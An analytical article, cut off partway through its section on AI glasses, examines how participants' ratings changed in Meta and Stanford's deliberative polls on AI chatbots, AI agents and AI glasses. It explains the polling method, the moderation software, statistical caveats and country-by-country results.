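# Opinion change in deliberative polls on AI chatbots and agents: what the shifts show

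## How a deliberative poll on AI is run

In a deliberative poll, a sample of the population takes the same survey before and after reading briefing materials, discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts. Since 2023, Facebook's owner, Meta, and the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University have held such polls, which Meta calls Community Forums, on how AI should behave. The first was about chatbots, and later ones were about AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf, such as booking or buying) and glasses with an AI assistant. Participants rate a series of proposals, and for many of these the average rating changes between the two surveys.

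If people answer differently after a weekend of discussion, is the second answer better considered, or has something else moved it? At least six explanations are available:

- Time passed between the two surveys, and opinions about a fast-moving technology may drift whether or not anyone discusses it.
- Some people who first answered "do not know" picked a side the second time, which changes the percentages although nobody switched sides.
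- People whose first answer was unusually high or low, partly by chance, tend to answer closer to the average when asked again, an effect called regression to the mean.
- The briefing materials or the experts favored certain conclusions, and participants followed them.
- The small group exerted pressure, so that people matched what the others said (conformity) or moved further in the direction the group already leaned (group polarization).
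- Participants understood and weighed the relevant facts and reasons, and their new answers express a reflective judgment.

Several of these can be true of the same poll, and even the same person. A one-point shift in an average could be part drift, part briefing and part judgment, and the average alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

### Origin of the method and what it claims to measure

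James Fishkin, who now directs the Stanford lab, introduced deliberative polling in the 1990s, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), a chapter by the builders of the software that the AI forums use. An ordinary poll records what people think now, even if they have barely thought about the subject. Fishkin wanted to know what the public would think if it could consider the question under good conditions. By good conditions he meant, roughly, balanced information, arguments from both sides, access to experts, and a discussion that louder or better-placed people do not dominate. His center organized more than fifty in-person polls between 1990 and 2017, on subjects including energy policy in Texas and a constitutional change in Mongolia. A typical poll brought 200 to 300 people together for several days.

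Nobody can check this counterfactual claim directly, because that would require briefing a whole country and polling it again. It depends on the sample resembling the population and on the event supplying the good conditions.

This claim is also about the second answer, not the size of the shift. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the lab's report on the chatbot forum, counts an unchanged opinion as a considered judgment too, because the participants kept it after hearing the counterarguments. That is fair if they engaged with those counterarguments. But we would also expect an unchanged average if nobody had thought about the proposal, so a proposal with no shift needs supporting evidence just as much as one with a large shift.

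### From the first survey to the second

A polling firm recruits a sample that resembles each country's population and gives them the first survey. The survey covers the proposals, their use of AI and their general attitudes to it. It also tests knowledge, for example with a multiple-choice question on what a "hallucination" by a language model is (a false or made-up output). Some recruits go into a control group, which answers both surveys but gets no briefing and doesn't take part in the event.

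Participants then receive the briefing materials, which introduce the technology and set out arguments for and against each proposal. Video versions play during the event. For the forum on AI glasses, the lab also offered a chatbot that answered only questions about the briefing materials. Among US participants, 56.5% used it (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). In India, 85.2% did, according to a companion report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The amount of briefing therefore varied among participants in the same poll, depending on how much they chose to use.

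The event is online and alternates between small groups and plenary sessions. Each group has eight to ten people, according to Meta's page about the forums. A group works through a set of proposals with the pros and cons on screen, and near the end of the session it writes questions for the experts. According to Gelauff and colleagues, each member can submit one question, and the group ranks the submissions. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which awards points by position, and the group edits the questions in order of their scores. Two more rounds of ranking select two questions to send forward.

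In the plenary, a panel of experts with competing views answers the groups' questions. Meta also expects the panelists to correct misinformation from the small-group discussions, since nothing in those discussions corrects it.

Participants then answer the second survey individually, as they did the first. The group does not have to agree on anything or vote on the proposals, unlike citizens' juries and similar bodies, which usually end with a joint recommendation. Collecting individual answers again makes it possible to compare the averages from the two surveys, and having no joint decision removes one obvious occasion for people to conform.

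Participants answer one survey before the briefing, discussion and expert panel, and another after all three, with none in between. A control group can show what would have happened without these activities, but not which of them changed participants' opinions. Gelauff and colleagues write that researchers still have to disentangle the causes of opinion shifts, and suggest that the platform's logs of who said what to whom could help.

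### The platform

Human moderators led the small groups in the older, in-person polls. The AI forums use the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video-meeting website that the lab developed with Stanford's Crowdsourced Democracy Team, led by the computer scientist Ashish Goel. It dates from 2018, and more than 30,000 people had used it by the end of 2025. The platform moderates mostly through timers, queues and prompts, and has no artificial host with a face or voice. Gelauff and colleagues describe the moderation as follows.

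The software lets one person speak at a time and mutes everyone else. Anyone who wants to talk clicks a button to join a queue that the whole group can see. A turn lasts 45 seconds by default. The speaker can then rejoin the back of the queue, or continue if nobody else is waiting. An "interrupt" button allows 15 seconds of simultaneous speech, which people mainly use to report a sound problem or ask for a quick clarification.

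If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software shows everyone in the room a message encouraging them to speak. It sends a private message to anyone who has been quiet for a set time, typically three minutes. Some of these messages ask for the person's thoughts, and others quote the argument from the current agenda item that the group has discussed least. Quoting neglected arguments is a sensible way to keep a group from ignoring half of the case, but it also steers the conversation back toward the arguments in the briefing, so the briefing continues to influence the discussion after participants have read it.

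According to the lab's reports on the forums, the platform intervened in cases of incivility, though a human supervisor decides how to respond. Software transcribes the speech as it happens, scores it for toxicity and checks it against a list of words. Participants can also report one another. A suspicious contribution triggers a quick poll of the uninvolved group members. The supervisor sees the result and can then message the person, stop them from speaking for a while or remove them.

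The group controls the pace, within limits. Any member can call a private vote on moving to the next item. The vote passes if more than half of the responses, and at least two, are in favor. As the time for an item runs out, the software asks whether the group has covered all the arguments. It moves the group on regardless at 120% of the allotted time, except on the last item, which ends on schedule.

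The platform does not summarize the discussion, correct false statements or poll people on the substance, because Fishkin's guidelines for human moderators rule out all three.

The automated moderator itself probably doesn't move opinions much. Gelauff and colleagues cite a trial in Finland in which Kimmo Grönlund and his colleagues randomly assigned people to discussion in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform with no human moderator. Opinions shifted to a similar degree in all three formats. The trial is good evidence about the effect of the choice of moderator, but it doesn't measure the effect of anything the formats shared, such as talking in a group.

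### The forums on AI

In 2022, Meta tried the approach first on climate misinformation and then on bullying in virtual reality. Four forums since then have dealt with AI. The table combines participant numbers from the lab and Meta with the small-group schedules that Gelauff and colleagues list.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants | Small-group time scheduled per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
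| October 2023 | AI chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 3.8 hours in 4 sessions |
| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 3 hours in 3 sessions |
| November 2025 (industry-wide) | AI agents | India, United States | 503 | 2.5 hours in 2 sessions |
| November 2025 | AI glasses | India, United States | 261 in India, 319 in the United States | 5 hours in 4 sessions |

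Each country's sample is a separate poll. Chang and colleagues describe the 2023 event as four independent deliberations, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) treats the 2024 event as five. Participants talked only with people from their own country, so a total such as 1,545 is a poor guide to the precision of any one result.

Sources give different participant counts for the glasses forum. Meta lists 550 participants, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's press release, *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, splits them into 300 Americans and 250 Indians. The full reports give the higher counts shown in the table. Those are the counts to use because the published percentages come from the same reports.

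Participants spent less time in discussion than the phrase "a weekend of discussion" suggests. Gelauff and colleagues report the total time people spent in the small-group rooms. Divided by the number of people who had a place in a room, this is about 2.0 hours each in 2023 and 2024, and about 1.7 hours each in both forums of November 2025. People who dropped out lower these averages a little, but even if every recorded hour belonged to someone who finished the poll, the averages would be only about 2.1 and 1.8 hours. They are below the scheduled time probably because people missed sessions. They don't include time spent reading or listening to the experts.

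The 2023 agenda was also full, with 38 proposals under twelve headings, such as whether chatbots should seem human or discuss offensive topics. The four sessions were scheduled to last 3.8 hours in total, but each included 15 minutes for writing questions and about 5 minutes of recorded instructions. Splitting the remaining time equally leaves around twelve minutes per heading, including the explainer video. In that time, a group of ten could fit in at most sixteen full turns of 45 seconds, or one or two per person. The 2024 forum had only nineteen proposals, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab.

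### Who pays, who asks and who checks the briefing

Meta says it invests in its Community Forums. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* that Meta is also supporting a group of independent researchers who analyze the forum data. It is less clear who funded the industry-wide forum, in which Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part. The lab describes these companies as collaborators in its announcements but doesn't name a funder.

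Meta begins by setting the agenda, looking for topics that matter to society, involve hard tradeoffs and reach beyond a single product. In 2023 it also selected the four countries. For the industry-wide forum, the questions came from a group of companies convened by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, with advice from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* lists better "product market fit" among the expected benefits, along with trust and common industry standards. So the companies wanted to learn what people would like from their products, which is a legitimate aim but a narrower one than asking what the public thinks about AI.

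Meta develops the briefing materials with the lab and other outside experts. For the chatbot and glasses forums, an advisory committee then vetted the materials and supplied many of the experts for the panels. For the industry-wide forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names some of the reviewers as the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital-rights group) and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of these reviewers also sat on the panels. Outside review is a safeguard against one-sided material, but the overlap makes the expert panel a weaker check on the briefing than a panel of experts who had not reviewed it.

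In the same announcement, Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, promised another industry-wide forum later in 2026, with more companies. No sign of it had been published by late November. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, the web page for a symposium the lab held in July, lists only the 2025 forum. A seminar notice in Stanford FSI's *Information Technology*, a listing by the university's institute for international studies, mentions a "recently completed" 2026 forum. But the notice links to the write-up of the November 2025 event and names the same six companies and two countries, so the year is most likely a mistake.

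### The rating scale

Participants rate most proposals on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), with 5 as the middle. The lab publishes the average rating and the shares of participants who were opposed, in the middle, in favor, or answered "do not know".

One proposal from 2023 was that chatbots should draw on a person's earlier conversations to serve that person better, "even if the user is not informed". Chang and colleagues report that US participants gave it an average rating of 5.11 in the first survey. The average was close to 5 because the 43.7% in favor and the 35.7% opposed nearly balanced each other. Only 10.2% placed themselves in the middle. After the event, the average fell to 4.15.

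The remaining 10.4% answered "do not know". They count in the percentages but not in the average of 5.11, because they gave no number. If some of them give a number in the second survey, the two averages will cover slightly different groups of people.

A difference between two averages shows only the net change, so it can hide a lot of individual movement. If one person moves from 2 to 6 and another from 8 to 4, both cross the middle of the scale, but their average stays at 5.

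A few questions don't use the scale. In the 2023 survey, for example, participants picked one of four options for how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot, ranging from every reply to never. Answers to such a question have no average, so only the share of people choosing each option can be compared.

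## Reading the before-and-after results on chatbots, 2023

The US average that fell from 5.11 to 4.15 belongs to one of three proposals about memory. In each of them, a chatbot uses a person's past conversations to offer the best user experience. They differ in whether the user knows about it and can do anything about it. Chang and colleagues give these average ratings before and after the event:

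| A chatbot should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even without telling the user | 5.08 → 4.02 | 4.14 → 3.23 | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.11 → 4.15 |
| if it tells the user | 7.88 → 7.76 | 7.35 → 7.10 | 7.17 → 7.67 | 6.87 → 6.96 |
| if it tells the user, who can also view and delete the history | 7.95 → 8.27 | 7.60 → 7.84 | 7.32 → 8.15 | 6.98 → 7.50 |

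Support for using the history without telling the user fell by 0.7 to 1.1 points in all four countries. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the average started almost exactly at the scale's midpoint. After deliberation, opponents outnumbered supporters in all four countries. In the United States, opposition rose from 35.7% to 51.8%.

The option to delete the history also mattered more after the event. Adding it to a chatbot that tells the user had raised the average by 0.07 to 0.25 points before the event, depending on the country, and raised it by 0.48 to 0.74 afterwards. Participants had just discussed these proposals side by side, so some may have read the second survey more carefully, but that would still make their second answers more informative than their first.

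The survey included a note explaining that "informing" users meant somehow reminding or notifying them about the chatbot's design. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a study comparing chatbots' influence on opinions with that of deliberative polls, reprints the wording. Respondents who agreed were therefore accepting a notice, not necessarily a request for permission. Chang and colleagues describe similar answers about humanlike chatbots as support for "user consent", which is a stronger condition than the one in the survey.

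One proposal mentioned permission for personalizing a chatbot with data such as the user's online activity. A majority in every country supported it, from 58.4% in Germany to 83.2% in Brazil. When permission wasn't mentioned, 65.0% of Brazilians but only 32.1% of Germans were in favor. None of these averages changed much. Opinion moved by as much as a point against undisclosed use of past conversations, so it is a little odd that it hardly moved on online activity. Perhaps the words "even if the user is not informed" made the difference, since the proposal on online activity left open whether the user would know.

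Meta's summaries blur the differences between the versions. Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that agreement with using past conversations "as long as people are informed" rose through the deliberations. The share in favor rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes an "overwhelming consensus" for the same proposal. That fairly describes support of between 74% and 84% after deliberation, but support was already between 67% and 78% beforehand.

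### What the asterisks mean

Chang and colleagues use asterisks to mark statistically significant changes. One asterisk means that if the population's average had not changed, fewer than 5% of samples would show a change this large. Two asterisks mean fewer than 1%, and three mean fewer than 0.1%. With 336 to 414 participants per country, changes smaller than about 0.3 points usually get no asterisk, but some may still be real.

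The main tables and the appendix sometimes disagree about which changes are significant. Spain's changes on the three memory proposals each have three asterisks in the main table and none in the appendix. This is probably an error in the appendix, because the averages are identical and the appendix marks much smaller Spanish changes as significant. Brazil's rise of 0.40 points on humanlike design for users who know about it has no asterisk in the main table and one in the appendix, but a result that depends on a single asterisk is too weak to rely on anyway.

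The tables on sources and perspectives give percentages, but their asterisks seem to come mostly from tests on the averages. Germany's 1.8-point fall in support for international perspectives has an asterisk, for example, while Spain's 8-point rise has none. So an asterisk next to a percentage doesn't reliably show that the percentage itself changed significantly.

The asterisks probably also overstate the statistical significance of the shifts a little. The lab used an ordinary t-test, which treats each participant as independent. But participants talked in 166 small groups, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, and people who heard the same discussion may have shifted together.

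### Telling users that they are talking to a bot

One question was how often a chatbot should say that it is a bot. US support for saying so with every response fell from 33.6% to about 19%. Support also fell in Spain, from 21.6% to about 6%, and in Germany, from 19.9% to about 12%, but it barely changed in Brazil, where it stayed above 25%.

Participants still cared about disclosure after the event. The share who thought reminders unnecessary fell from 11.9% to 4% in Brazil and fell slightly in the other three countries, where it was already small. Support grew in all four countries both for periodic reminders and for telling users once, when they register. Telling users at registration was then the most popular answer everywhere, though it led periodic reminders only narrowly in Spain and the United States.

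Notification at registration gained 8.3 points and periodic reminders gained 9.4, but people could have moved between the answers in any direction. The percentages therefore can't establish what Chang and colleagues write, that Americans abandoned constant reminders in favor of notification at registration.

The appendix also gives an average for this question, although its answers are not points on a rating scale. The US average rises from 2.18 to 2.33. Numbering the four answers from 1 to 4 does not reproduce the published averages, but adding "don't know" as a 5 does, for all four countries in both surveys. This treats "don't know" as the strongest opposition to reminders, so it is best to ignore the average and any comparison that uses it.

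### Humanlike design and emotional cues

For one question, participants placed themselves on a scale from never designing chatbots to be humanlike to making them as humanlike as possible. The proposals that followed added conditions.

| Question or proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How humanlike should chatbots be? | 5.64 → 5.59 | 5.20 → 4.77 | 4.80 → 5.57 | 5.09 → 4.91 |
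| As humanlike as possible, even without telling the user | 3.94 → 3.32 | 2.76 → 2.07 | 3.20 → 2.78 | 3.30 → 2.76 |
| As humanlike as possible, if the user knows | 6.14 → 6.54 | 5.91 → 5.96 | 5.38 → 6.27 | 5.56 → 5.66 |
| Use the user's emotional cues, only if the user knows | 6.69 → 7.16 | 7.02 → 7.42 | 5.86 → 6.57 | 6.01 → 6.13 |
| Draw out the user's deepest thoughts and feelings, only if the user knows | 6.88 → 7.32 | 5.89 → 5.83 | 5.93 → 6.46 | 6.04 → 5.90 |

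In Spain, the share on the humanlike side of the general question rose from 37.7% to 53.7%. In the other countries, that share moved by four points or less. Germany's average moved in the opposite direction to Spain's, and the share of Germans on the "not humanlike" side rose from 37.0% to 45.4%. This is the only question on the 0 to 10 scale where two countries moved significantly in opposite directions.

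In the United States, the share on the humanlike side rose by four points while the average fell slightly. This can happen because a 6 and a 10 count equally toward the share, while the average also depends on how strongly people feel, so both are worth checking before describing a country as more or less favorable.

Participants in all four countries became more opposed to humanlike chatbots that don't tell users they are talking to a chatbot. After the event, a majority in each country supported humanlike chatbots as long as users know.

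German participants were more supportive of chatbots responding to feelings than of chatbots drawing them out. After the event, 76.3% supported the use of emotional cues, but only 56.2% supported tactics for getting users to express their deepest thoughts and feelings. The gap was about half as large before the event.

### Net change and gross change

Chang and colleagues write that 16% of Spanish participants "changed their minds" about humanlike design. That figure is the difference between 37.7% and 53.7%, a net change, so we cannot tell from it how many people changed their minds.

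Support for humanlike design among Spanish participants rose from 38% before the event to 54% afterwards. Out of every 100 people, 16 could have joined the supporters while none left, or 36 could have joined while 20 left, in which case 56 people moved. The published percentages are compatible with anywhere from 16% to 100% of participants having moved. Even if only 16% moved, they did not necessarily all switch from opposing to supporting humanlike design. Some may have started in the middle or with no opinion, since both of those groups shrank.

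Gross change is the individual movement in either direction, including the moves that cancel out. Measuring it requires each person's two answers, which the published tables do not contain. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, had those answers for an early British deliberative poll on crime. They counted three things:

- the share of people who gave a different answer on the five-point scale
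- the share who changed side, including those who moved into or out of the middle
- the share who crossed completely from one side to the other.

The average answer on whether death is the most appropriate sentence for some crimes barely changed, from 3.80 to 3.79, but 42.3% of participants gave a different answer the second time, 20.8% changed side, and 8.2% crossed over completely. The average on ending the presumption of innocence also hardly moved, but more than half of participants gave a different answer.

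In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyzed individual answers to 44 questions from the 2023 chatbot forum. For every pair of participants, they checked whether the person with the higher rating in the first survey still had the higher rating in the second. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. It equals 1 if everyone keeps the same rank, even if the whole group moves up by two points.

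The median tau across the questions was 0.327, which corresponds to about two-thirds of pairs keeping their order and one-third swapping, though the exact split depends partly on how the researchers broke ties. A lot of individual change therefore doesn't show up in the averages. But the median was 0.385 in the control group, so the order changed nearly as much among people who didn't attend. Gross change is poor evidence of deliberation until we subtract the change that occurs when people simply answer twice.

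A small change in an average can also hide opposite shifts within the group. One proposal would let users interact with chatbots however they like within the law, whether or not they are informed. Spain's average on it rose from 5.56 to 5.66, but Chang and colleagues report that support fell among 18- to 24-year-olds and rose among older participants. The younger group had only about 35 Spaniards, so the split may not be reliable.

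Whether net or gross change matters more depends on the question. Han, Fishkin and Luskin, in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, argue that net change matters more for democracy, because policies and election outcomes stay the same if individual shifts in opinion cancel out. Net change is also the right measure for a company asking whether the public would accept a chatbot that remembers conversations. Gross change is the better starting point for asking whether the event affected individuals.

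Broxmeyer writes that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%", but this figure may describe a gain in knowledge rather than a change in opinion. The only 20.5-point change in the April 2024 report is the increase in Germans who could say what a chatbot "hallucination" is. No country's share on any proposal moved by more than 16.1 points.

### Offensive content and narrower roles

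After the event, about two-thirds or more of participants in each country wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default. Average responses to these questions moved by at most 0.31 points.

Participants were more divided about exceptions. Before the event, 52.4% of Brazilians and 45.1% of Americans thought that a chatbot with an entertaining character should be able to respond in ways some people find offensive. Afterwards, support had fallen to 45.7% in Brazil and risen to 52.7% in the US. Brazil's average fell by 0.39 and the US average rose by 0.34, though only the US change has an asterisk.

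Brazilians also became less willing to let assistants give offensive responses (5.50 to 5.02) or to let all chatbots do so if users know about it (6.13 to 5.61). They started as the most tolerant of the four countries on all three proposals, so these two shifts brought them closer to the others.

Spanish participants became more favorable to unpredictable, edgy chatbots for amusement (the average rose from 5.55 to 6.11). They also became more supportive of stopping chatbots with entertaining personalities from answering questions about anything else (5.50 to 6.40). These views are fairly compatible, because a chatbot can be riskier if it has a narrower job. They also became more supportive of keeping task-based chatbots to their task (5.75 to 6.56).

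Americans became more supportive of restricting both kinds of chatbot to their purpose. Support for restricting entertaining chatbots rose by 15.6 points, but opposition fell by only 2.7, and much of the rest of the gain coincided with a drop in "don't know" answers. Opinion in Brazil and Germany changed little on either restriction.

### Sources and perspectives

Another set of proposals concerned whose perspectives a chatbot should use when explaining the tradeoffs on a topic. Brazilians became less supportive of using the perspectives of international organizations when these conflict with local or national views. Their average rating fell from 7.49 to 6.77, and the share in favor fell from 70.0% to 62.4%. In Spain, the share in favor rose from 47.1% to 55.1%, although the increase in the average rating was not significant. The gap between the two countries' shares in favor narrowed from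 22.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

Before the event, 53.5% of Brazilians supported drawing on national organizations regardless of their human rights records, and almost the same share, 53.4%, supported doing so unless the organizations' perspectives violated human rights or marginalized some groups. After the event, support for the first proposal fell to 43.7% and support for the second rose to 61.3%. As with deleting the chat history, participants' answers now depended much more on a condition in the proposal. This suggests that they had not simply become more attached to national institutions.

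In Germany, Spain and the United States, support for national and local perspectives with the human rights condition rose by 8.6 to 13.1 points. Support without the condition changed less and never reached a majority. A proposal that chatbots should give the tradeoffs "from the country in which they were created" also gained about 9 to 13 points in these countries. Participants could have taken that phrase to mean where the chatbot's maker was, where it was legally based or whose culture was behind its training data, so the increase is difficult to act on.

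The results on sources don't show the same growing attention to differences. US support rose for all three kinds of source in the survey: peer-reviewed science and major press outlets, globally recognized authorities such as the World Health Organization, and the user's national organizations. Average support rose significantly only for national organizations in Germany (from 5.32 to 5.80) and only for science and the press in Brazil (from 6.60 to 7.09).

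These proposals also conflict with one another. One would have chatbots source their information "primarily" from global authorities, and another "primarily" from national organizations. In Brazil, 77% supported the first after the event and 69% supported the second, so at least 46% supported both. The same calculation gives minimums of 44% in Spain, 35% in Germany and 24% in the United States. All four minimums were higher than before the event, though only barely in Brazil. Some participants may have taken "primarily" to mean only that the source is a good one. Either way, the percentages show which sources people find acceptable, but not which they would choose when the sources disagree.

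### Companionship and other opinions that hardly moved

Large majorities wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, not romantic relationships. Support ranged from 67.6% to 77.7% across the four countries before the event. Afterwards it was 78.2% in Brazil, 77.8% in Germany, 76.6% in Spain and 72.8% in the United States. The only significant change in average score was a small fall in Germany, from 8.23 to 7.94, which was still the second-highest of the four.

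Participants also continued to oppose using a chatbot to help with human relationships if the other person doesn't know. Only Brazil's average changed significantly, falling from 4.44 to 3.99. Chang and colleagues present the question as one about romance, but the wording that Hewitt and colleagues reprint refers only to "relationships with other humans", which could equally cover a message to a friend or colleague.

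The appendix covers 35 questions on the 0 to 10 scale. The average changed significantly on 15 of them in the United States, 13 in Germany, 12 in Brazil and 12 in Spain. The count for Spain includes three memory proposals that lack the asterisks the appendix uses to mark significant changes. In every country, more than half the averages showed no clear change. Even if nothing had changed, about two questions per country would get an asterisk by chance.

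The lab's argument for treating unchanged results as considered judgments depends on participants having kept their opinions. A stable average does not show that they did, as in the case of the British participants' answers on the death penalty.

When a large majority takes the same side before and after the event, the percentages give a minimum for how many people held that position both times. In Germany, 77.7% supported the limit to friendly companionship before the event and 77.8% afterwards, so at least 55% must have supported it both times, whatever their reasons. The minimum in the United States is about 40%. An evenly divided result gives no such minimum. In Brazil, 47.5% were on the humanlike side of the design question before the event and 48.2% afterwards, and as far as the published figures show, the two groups could be entirely different people.

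## Reading the results on AI agents and AI glasses, 2024 and 2025

The lab published before-and-after tables for the forum on AI glasses, similar to those for chatbots. Stanford's and Meta's summaries of the two forums on AI agents contain few figures and mostly describe where opinion stood after the event. Final opinions alone can't show whether deliberation changed anyone's mind, though they are useful to a company deciding what to build.

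In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were "more open to agent autonomy" if they had privacy safeguards and control over the agent. "More" here compares agents with and without safeguards, so the finding doesn't show that opinions changed. Participants may have made the same distinction before the event.

### AI agents, October 2024

Chang and colleagues explain that the first forum on agents covered how proactive and personalized agents should be and how they should interact with users.

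Participants supported agents remembering their earlier conversations, but the summaries differ on how conditional this support was. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab writes in its announcement that participants supported it "especially if" transparency and user controls were in place, while Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* uses "as long as". The first wording implies some support for memory without safeguards, and the second implies little or none. The difference matters because opinion in the chatbot forum turned against using past conversations without telling the user.

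According to CDDRL's more specific summary, participants preferred letting users actively choose whether the agent remembers, rather than making memory the default or asking only once. They also wanted reminders that the agent could personalize their experience. In 2023, by contrast, the most popular way to disclose that a chatbot is a bot was to tell users once, at registration. These preferences are compatible because users may change their minds about what a chatbot should remember, but the fact that it is a bot won't change.

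Participants wanted proactive agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if the user couldn't see what the agents were doing. They also preferred agents tailored to a culture or region over standardized ones.

The lab's announcement lists support for humanlike agents that can respond to emotional cues. CDDRL reports that participants also wanted users to know when an agent was picking up on such cues and responding in humanlike ways, a condition the announcement omits. Participants also found it more acceptable for an agent to help with a user's relationships if the other person knew.

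These results are all final positions, each combining five countries, so they can hide how opinion shifted within each country. In 2023, for example, ratings of how humanlike chatbots should be rose in Spain and fell in Germany, but the four-country average barely changed (5.18 to 5.21).

CDDRL reports that approval fell for the statements that "people will feel less lonely with AI" and that more proactive agents are intrusive. It rose for the statements that agents save companies time and resources and that they help people become more creative. Three of these shifts favor AI, but the one about loneliness doesn't, so participants didn't simply become more enthusiastic about AI in general. The summary doesn't give the size of any of the shifts.

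The share of participants who had used AI also rose. In Turkey, it went from nearly 70% to 84%. CDDRL takes the increase as a sign that participants wanted to learn more about AI. Some probably tried AI for the first time between the surveys, but others may have learned from the briefing that a tool they already used counts as AI.

### AI agents, November 2025

In the industry-wide forum, participants from India and the United States favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. They were open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as privacy protections or a requirement that users approve an action before the agent finalizes it. Meta adds that participants supported agents for repetitive tasks and wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

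The lab writes that participants indicated this openness "in deliberation", which could refer to what they said in the small groups, their answers to the second survey, or both. Comments in the groups can show that an idea appealed to some people, but only survey answers can show how many agreed.

Users who approve an agent's final action can stop a wrong payment or booking, but by then the agent may already have read their medical or bank records. This may be why the lab lists privacy as a separate safeguard.

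As in 2024, participants preferred culturally tailored agents to standardized ones. They wanted agents to ask about their norms rather than infer them from location or language. That seems sensible, since inference would probably be wrong most often for migrants and minorities, whose norms may differ from those of the people around them.

Neither summary gives a percentage for any of these findings, before or after.

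### A survey on agents without deliberation

Before the forum, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed more than a thousand people around the world about agents, with no briefing or discussion. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten respondents preferred AI that asks permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes it slower. The examples were handling money, suggesting medical actions and organizing family logistics. Among people who use AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes a mistake. Nearly half of all respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps.

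So people can want to approve an agent's actions without having deliberated about it. Deliberation may have strengthened or weakened that preference among the forum's participants, or given them better reasons for it, but we would need their answers from before the deliberation to know.

The survey isn't an independent check on the forum, though. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the organization developed the survey in close partnership with the forum and used the findings to inform it. A majority of respondents used AI every day, but almost none had let it handle their money, so on that subject, at least, they were mostly judging something they hadn't tried.

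### AI glasses: what moved in each country

The US figures below come from a report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, and the Indian figures come from its companion report. Here a single asterisk marks any statistically significant change. Each change is the difference between the surveys before and after deliberation, because the figures in both reports are given without subtracting the control group's change.

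| Proposal | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses are always processing the surroundings and decide by themselves when to capture | 3.12 → 2.35* | 5.67 → 4.40* |
| The user controls processing and directs each capture | 7.95 → 8.59* | 7.82 → 7.95 |
| In public, people decide for themselves how to use the glasses | 6.76 → 7.06 | 7.42 → 6.91* |
| In public, governments decide | 4.05 → 4.25 | 6.53 → 7.05* |
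| In public, the AI assistant decides | 3.02 → 2.69 | 6.19 → 5.07* |
| In public, there are no rules | 4.24 → 3.20* | 4.91 → 4.12* |
| At work or school, people decide for themselves | 5.70 → 5.55 | 7.07 → 6.22* |
| At work or school, the workplace or school decides | 6.53 → 7.83* | 7.32 → 7.67 |
| At work or school, there are no rules | 3.42 → 2.29* | 4.96 → 4.26* |
| In private, people decide for themselves | 7.48 → 8.30* | 7.46 → 7.63 |

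The two reports give averages for 27 proposals, including some about a future in which many people wear AI glasses. Twelve averages changed significantly in the United States and nine in India. Five changed significantly in both countries, and all five fell. Two of those five proposals were for always-on capture, one now and one ten years from now. The other three were for no rules in public, no rules at work or school, and no rules in public once the glasses are common.

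American opposition to always-on capture rose from 54.7% before deliberation to 72.7% after, while the middle and don't-know groups shrank. The lab describes American support as consistently low, at 18.2% before and 16.0% after, which leaves out most of the change. In India, the average crossed the midpoint as support fell from 52.5% to 39.4% and opposition rose from 30.1% to 51.8%. The text of the India report gives final support as 29.4%, but this must be a misprint, since the percentages in its table add up to 100 only with 39.4%.

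Support for user-directed capture ended at similar levels in both countries, 85.5% in the United States and 81.2% in India, but only American support had changed, rising from 72.5%. In its press release, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes strong support for user control in both countries, which is accurate for final opinions but isn't evidence of a change in India.

The gap between the averages for user-directed and always-on capture grew by 1.4 points in each country. In India, nearly all of the growth came from a fall in the always-on average, while in the United States both averages moved. Participants cared more about whether the user was in control after the event than before it, as they did with deleting a chatbot's history.

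In the small groups, people worried that always-on glasses would record others against their will and that the recordings could leak. They were more accepting of glasses that record on their own in emergencies or to help disabled people interpret their surroundings. The two reports illustrate these reasons with some of the same word-for-word quotations, although the Americans deliberated in English and the Indians separately in Hindi. The quotations therefore can't be used as evidence of what participants in either country were thinking.

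### Who should set the rules for glasses

American support for workplaces and schools setting their own rules rose by 1.30 points, the largest change in either country. The share in favor went from 62.7% to 80.4%.

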